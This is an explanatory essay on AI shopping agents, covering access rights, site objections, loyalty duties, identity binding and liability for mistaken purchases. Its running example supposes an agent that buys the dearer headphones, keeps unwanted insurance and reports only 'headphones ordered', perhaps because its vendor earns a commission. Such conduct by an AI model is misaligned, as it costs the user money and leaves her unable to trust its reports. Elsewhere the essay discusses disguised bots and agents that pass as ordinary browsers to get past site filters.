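The appeals court decided that, under one hacking law, the customer is probably the one who enters Amazon's store. The decision doesn't settle whose wishes an agent should follow when the customer, the shop and the agent's vendor want different things, or who should pay when the agent makes a mistake.

Suppose Ana tells her agent to buy the cheaper of two pairs of wireless headphones at Example Audio, with no extras. Pair A costs 80 euros and pair B costs 88. The agent buys B and leaves pre-ticked 12-euro insurance in the basket, so Ana pays 100 euros instead of 80. The positions in this debate differ mainly on who should have more control over that agent.

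### The right to send an agent

Bandara and colleagues propose that an agent should inherit its user's right of access, without gaining or losing any of it. The agent can read any page that people can read without logging in. If Ana subscribes to a magazine, her agent can read it too, using a token that names the agent and forbids training and redistribution. Ana may not copy a million pages for resale, so her agent may not either.

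The principle covers only visits that a person could have made. Bandara and colleagues want separate rules for two activities with no human equivalent: bulk collection to train commercial models, and a single system that serves publishers' content to millions of users. An on-demand fetcher stands in for a reader if it fetches a review to answer Ana's question, but not if its vendor stores the review and uses it to answer 50 other people. The magazine's server gets the same request in both cases.

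Bandara and colleagues propose that agents declare whom they represent and why, for example with the line `Agent-Intent: personal-use`. They admit that a dishonest operator can sign a false declaration and compare the problem to spam, which continued after email providers began to verify senders.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) points out that agents, unlike search engines and most browser extensions, can act inside a user's account. The agent still has no access rights of its own. The question is whether a user who may place an order by hand may have an agent place the same order. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* treats the agent as a tool the user has chosen, much like a browser, as long as it stays within what the user authorised and the limits that apply to the user.

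A site can often forbid a customer to lend her account to another person, which is an obvious objection to letting her agent use it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* replies that the two cases differ. If Ana lends her magazine login to a friend, the magazine may lose a subscription that the friend would have bought. An agent would never have bought one, and it gets no private benefit from what it reads.

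The point about lost subscriptions is convincing. The point about private benefit is true of the software but often not of the company that runs it, which may earn money from advertising or commissions. According to the same paper, the user is wronged if her agent also scrapes training data for its maker. The right to send an agent is therefore easiest to defend when the agent serves only its user.

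### Why a site might still refuse

An agent with the same rights as its user can still put much more load on a website. If 1,000 fans wait for concert tickets and each reloads the page once a minute, the site gets 1,000 requests a minute. If each fan instead sends an agent that checks every second, the site gets 60,000 requests a minute.

News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents more than 2,200 US publishers, argued in a brief supporting Amazon that disguised bots add bandwidth costs, distort the view and click counts advertisers rely on, and disrupt publishers' relationships with readers. It argued that a user can't pass on her access to a bot once the site has told the bot's operator to stay out, and that she could use an agent in her account only if its operator and the site had reached an agreement. The group concedes that reading public pages wouldn't by itself break the hacking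 law.

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, written for Amazon, Kaba (2025) argued that when agents identify themselves, a shop can monitor them and restrict those that make shopping worse. Perplexity's Comet agent, for example, didn't let customers add a product to a delivery already on its way to them. Kaba also objected that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for data security.

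Banks have an even stronger reason for caution, because a mistaken transfer can be hard to recover. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), some have begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts because they can't tell what the customer authorised.

On the other side, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026) warns that Amazon's reading of the law would give companies "veto power" over how the public uses open information on their websites. It also answers part of Kaba's complaint about data by pointing out that Comet keeps the user's Amazon password on her own device, whatever Perplexity's terms allow.

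The sites' arguments support different restrictions. Heavy traffic is a reason to limit agents' speed, distorted advertising counts are a reason to make agents identify themselves, and a bank's uncertainty is a reason to ask for proof before a payment. None of these is a good reason to stop Ana's agent from comparing two pairs of headphones at a human pace. The publishers' worst examples are bots that get past paywalls and copy articles in bulk, which Ana has no right to do herself and so can't authorize her agent to do. But a magazine that depends on advertising still loses a reader when an agent visits in her place, even if the agent is slow and honest.

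### What loyalty would require

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, calls a browser a "user agent" because it works for the person using it. *Web User Agents* (2026), a draft by W3C's architecture group, also applies the term to generative AI systems that help people use or act on websites. Such software owes protection, honesty and loyalty to its user.

Protection includes revealing as little data to sites as possible and helping the user avoid deception. Honesty means explaining what is happening in a form the user can understand. In an earlier draft, W3C's *Web User Agents* (2025), the section on honesty covered only this explanation. The 2026 text adds that software acting for a user must clearly communicate its actions and their consequences. Loyalty means putting the user's interests above everyone else's, including those of the company that makes the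 software.

If Ana's agent reported only "headphones ordered, 100 euros", it would fail the duty of honesty, because she couldn't tell that she had bought insurance. Whether it was disloyal depends on why it chose B. It may have misread a price, but the choice could be disloyal if B's manufacturer pays the vendor a commission. W3C lets a user agent collect payment for its services if the payment is fair and the user agreed to it beforehand. Ana might agree to a commission in general, but it is hard to call one fair if it leads her agent to choose the more expensive pair.

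W3C also forbids a user agent from making it hard to switch to another one, for example by storing the user's history or passwords in a form she can't take with her.

A loyal agent can still make promises to a site. W3C allows an agent to help its user make a credible commitment in return for a service, and to keep that commitment afterwards. For example, a magazine could let Ana's agent read an article on the condition that it doesn't store the text, and the agent wouldn't betray her by deleting its copy.

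The draft has no force so far, because W3C and its members haven't endorsed it and it sets no penalties. Its duties apply only to the software, so it doesn't oblige a shop to admit an agent that meets them.

### Who controls the agent

Users have less reason to expect loyalty from a company that earns money from the other side of the transaction. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes platform agents from "agent advocates". Large online companies or their challengers control platform agents and run them for their own benefit, while users control agent advocates, which act only for those users. An advocate might run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud.

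They expect platform agents to become the norm, because the big platforms already have the users, the data and the money. Such an agent could favour the platform's or advertisers' products, and people who rely on it would check less and less for themselves. It could also be very hard to leave. After years of learning what Ana likes, her agent would serve her better than any new one, even if she could export all her files.

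Kapoor and colleagues therefore want public support for open models and affordable computing power. They also suggest that competition regulators forbid platforms to block agents from the pages people use. Such a rule would go further than treating inherited access as a design principle, because a shop that turned away Ana's agent could be breaking the law.

They acknowledge several problems with their proposal. Many people may prefer a platform's agent because it is convenient. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI system is loyal, and a company that starts out making advocates could later give in to the same incentives as the platforms. They reply that agents lie on a spectrum, and that moving towards the user's end helps even if no agent reaches it.

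If Ana controlled the agent, a vendor that profits from B could no longer cause the wrong purchase, but the agent could still misread a price or overlook a ticked box.

### Tying the agent to someone responsible

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) consider accountability from the position of everyone who deals with an agent. An agent isn't a legal entity, so a shop can't sue it or bill it. They propose "identity binding", which means verifying who a person or company is and linking that identity to an agent or its actions.

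Chan and colleagues compare identity binding to a car's licence plate. Other drivers can read the plate but not the owner's name, and a registry connects the two. Similarly, a trusted intermediary could hold Ana's identity and reveal it only under set conditions, such as a legal claim. They don't recommend identity binding for every use of agents, because even the threat of losing anonymity can deter whistleblowers, and thieves could steal the stored identities.

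Chan and colleagues also propose oversight layers, which pause an agent before certain actions and record what a person approved. Such a record would show whether Ana saw the insurance before the order went through. Rollbacks would let her undo the order. But if vendors and users can easily undo mistakes, they have less reason to prevent them, and the shop has to handle the returns. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance as a remedy, for example by making users pay a premium or part of each loss.

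Identification and user control are compatible. Lazar is an author of both papers, and Kapoor and colleagues also want agents to carry an identifier, probably an anonymised one, that leads to a person or company who can answer for them. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that finding the responsible parties doesn't determine how to divide the loss between them.

### Who pays for the wrong headphones

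Shops have begun to hold customers responsible for what their agents buy. Target, a large US retailer, treats an agent's purchases as the customer's own and tells customers to review what their agents do, according to SlashGear's *You Should Remember This Warning When Using An AI Shopping Agent*. Target doesn't guarantee that an agent "will act exactly as you intend".

Such terms may not settle who is liable. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that the act may let a customer cancel a contract if she had no chance to prevent or correct an error before the purchase. A company can't avoid this rule by writing that the customer alone is liable. Ana would therefore have a stronger case if nobody had shown her the basket than if she had approved it without reading it.

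Ana's bank might not be able to help. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* reports that Regulation E, the US rule for electronic transfers, does not clearly address cases where an agent exceeds or misinterprets its instructions. The magazine expects more customers to ask their banks to reverse payments, and some shops to block agents as a result. In the UK, *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* (Coyle, 2026) examines the same problem in terms of consent and authentication. Ana may have approved a payment of 100 euros in her banking app without approving what the agent bought with it.

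A user may have a claim against the agent's vendor under UK consumer law. According to *AI shopping agents*, by the law firm CMS, a vendor commits a misleading commercial practice if its agent gets a consumer's instructions wrong and this leads the average consumer to make a purchase they wouldn't otherwise have made. The same applies if the vendor hides that a seller paid for promotion.

The shop could reply that it disclosed the insurance on the page. But The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* points out that disclosure rules assume a person is reading and deliberating. According to Total Retail, it is unclear whether telling an agent about a term counts as telling its user.

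### The same purchase under five arrangements

How easily Ana can get her 20 euros back also depends on how websites decide to treat agents.

**Sites admit only their own agents.** Ana has to give her instruction to Example Audio's software. The shop then has a record of both the conversation and the order, so it can easily confirm that she ruled out extras, and it is the obvious party to refund her. But it has the only record, earns more on B, and has no reason to tell her that a competitor sells A for 75 euros.

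Sites could admit only agents from a list of large, verified vendors. A shop would then know which company's agent placed an order, and the customer could complain to that company or try another on the list. Amazon may be moving in this direction. Customer Experience Dive reports that Amazon's chief executive expects to find ways to work with outside agents, though he says they lack customers' shopping history and often get prices wrong.

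But a place on a list doesn't prove that an agent is loyal. Chan and colleagues cite a study of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, in which certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Untrustworthy sites may have had more to gain from the certificate. Similarly, a listed vendor might take a commission on B, while a small open-source agent with no such conflict might never get onto the list.

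**Each agent carries a permission from its user that the shop can check.** Ana's signed permission allows one pair of wireless headphones for at most 100 euros, without extras, so the shop refuses the insurance. But if the permission format has a field for the maximum price and none for "the cheaper pair", the shop accepts the order for B, and Ana loses 8 euros instead of 20. She needs the agent's log to find out why it passed over A.

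**Sites sell access.** Example Audio probably lets agents in for free because it wants the sale. A magazine charges agents one cent for a review that finds the two pairs nearly identical. The agent's vendor skips the review to save the cent, so the agent relies on the shop's claim that B is a bestseller. Receipts would show which reviews the vendor bought, but paying for access doesn't make anyone responsible for what the agent buys.

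**Agents pass as ordinary browsers.** The shop can't prepare a special page for an agent it doesn't recognise, so Ana can open the same address and usually see the page the agent used. She can also choose any agent that gets past the filters. But the shop's records show an ordinary order from her account, so if she complains that an agent added the insurance, she has to prove that an agent was involved.

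| | Site's own agent | Listed vendors | Checkable delegation | Paid access | Ordinary browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does Ana see what the agent was shown? | If the shop shares its record | If the vendor gives her a log | Not from the permission alone | At most, receipts for paid pages | Usually, by opening the same page |
| Can she change agents? | Only by changing shops | Within the list | Yes, if sites accept any valid permission | Yes, among agents that can pay | Yes, until a site detects the new one |
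| Can an act be traced to an instruction? | Yes, in the shop's records | Yes, in the vendor's records | Yes, to the limits she signed | No | Only with the agent's own log |
| Who else pays the agent? | The shop, perhaps brands | Perhaps advertisers or sellers | The permission doesn't show this | Perhaps advertisers or sellers, to cover the fees | The site can't tell, and Ana may not know |
| What does the site learn about her? | Her whole conversation | Little until she logs in or pays | Her permission and usually her name | Little, since the vendor pays | What it learns from any browser |
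| Who answers for a mistake? | Most clearly the shop | A known vendor, if the law holds it liable | The shop, if it ignored her limits; otherwise disputed | Unsettled | In practice, usually Ana |

Delegation gives the best evidence of what Ana wanted, and a disguised agent gives her the best chance of checking what the shop displayed. A shop could provide both benefits by accepting signed permissions and showing the agents that carry them the same pages it shows people. None of the five arrangements reliably reveals a commission, so Ana has to depend on the vendor's honesty or on disclosure laws to learn about one.

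Real sites will probably mix these arrangements. For example, a shop might accept signed permissions only from listed vendors, which would give Ana good evidence about her order but little choice of agent.

### Can one design serve both the site and the user?

Example Audio considers an agent accountable if the shop can find someone to block, bill or sue. Ana considers it accountable if she can see what it did, correct it and replace it. The shop's definition favours identification, but every identified visit adds to what the shop knows about Ana.

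Identification can also help the customer. Kaba warned that people who ordered through Perplexity-managed Amazon accounts could have trouble returning products, because the orders weren't in their own accounts.

Bandara and colleagues write, "Anonymous is acceptable; unaccountable is not." A design that combines several of the proposals could come close to this aim. The agent browses with anonymous tokens that limit its requests. At checkout it presents Ana's signed permission, which tells the shop who is buying. Ana keeps the log of what the agent read and why it chose B, and she can release the relevant part in a dispute.

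With this design, the shop would refuse the insurance at checkout. Ana could check her log to see whether the agent had found the price of A. If it had, she could return B and ask the vendor to cover the postage. The shop could prove that it had followed her permission without knowing which other shops she had visited.

The design depends heavily on whoever keeps the records. An intermediary that holds identities could reveal them too readily or have them stolen. A vendor that writes its own log could leave out a commission, so the log is more reliable if Ana controls the agent. The shop could also sign the pages it serves so neither side could alter them afterwards.

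Better records also can't remove a conflict of interest. Bandara and colleagues acknowledge one over advertising, where publishers want agents to pass on their ads, AI companies want to protect their income, and users want answers without interruptions. They conclude that technical standards alone can't resolve this. Example Audio has a similar conflict with Ana if it profits when customers overlook the insurance.

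Sites also have more power than users to get the accountability they want. They can refuse an agent that doesn't identify itself, while Ana has no comparable way to demand a log from her vendor or an unaltered page from a shop. Kapoor and colleagues look to regulators to correct this imbalance.

Example Audio may give Ana one protection without a regulator requiring it, because the shop benefits too. If the shop makes sure she sees every item and can change the order before she pays, she has weaker grounds for cancelling the contract later. She can remove the insurance and notice that B costs more than A, and the shop learns only what it needs for the order.
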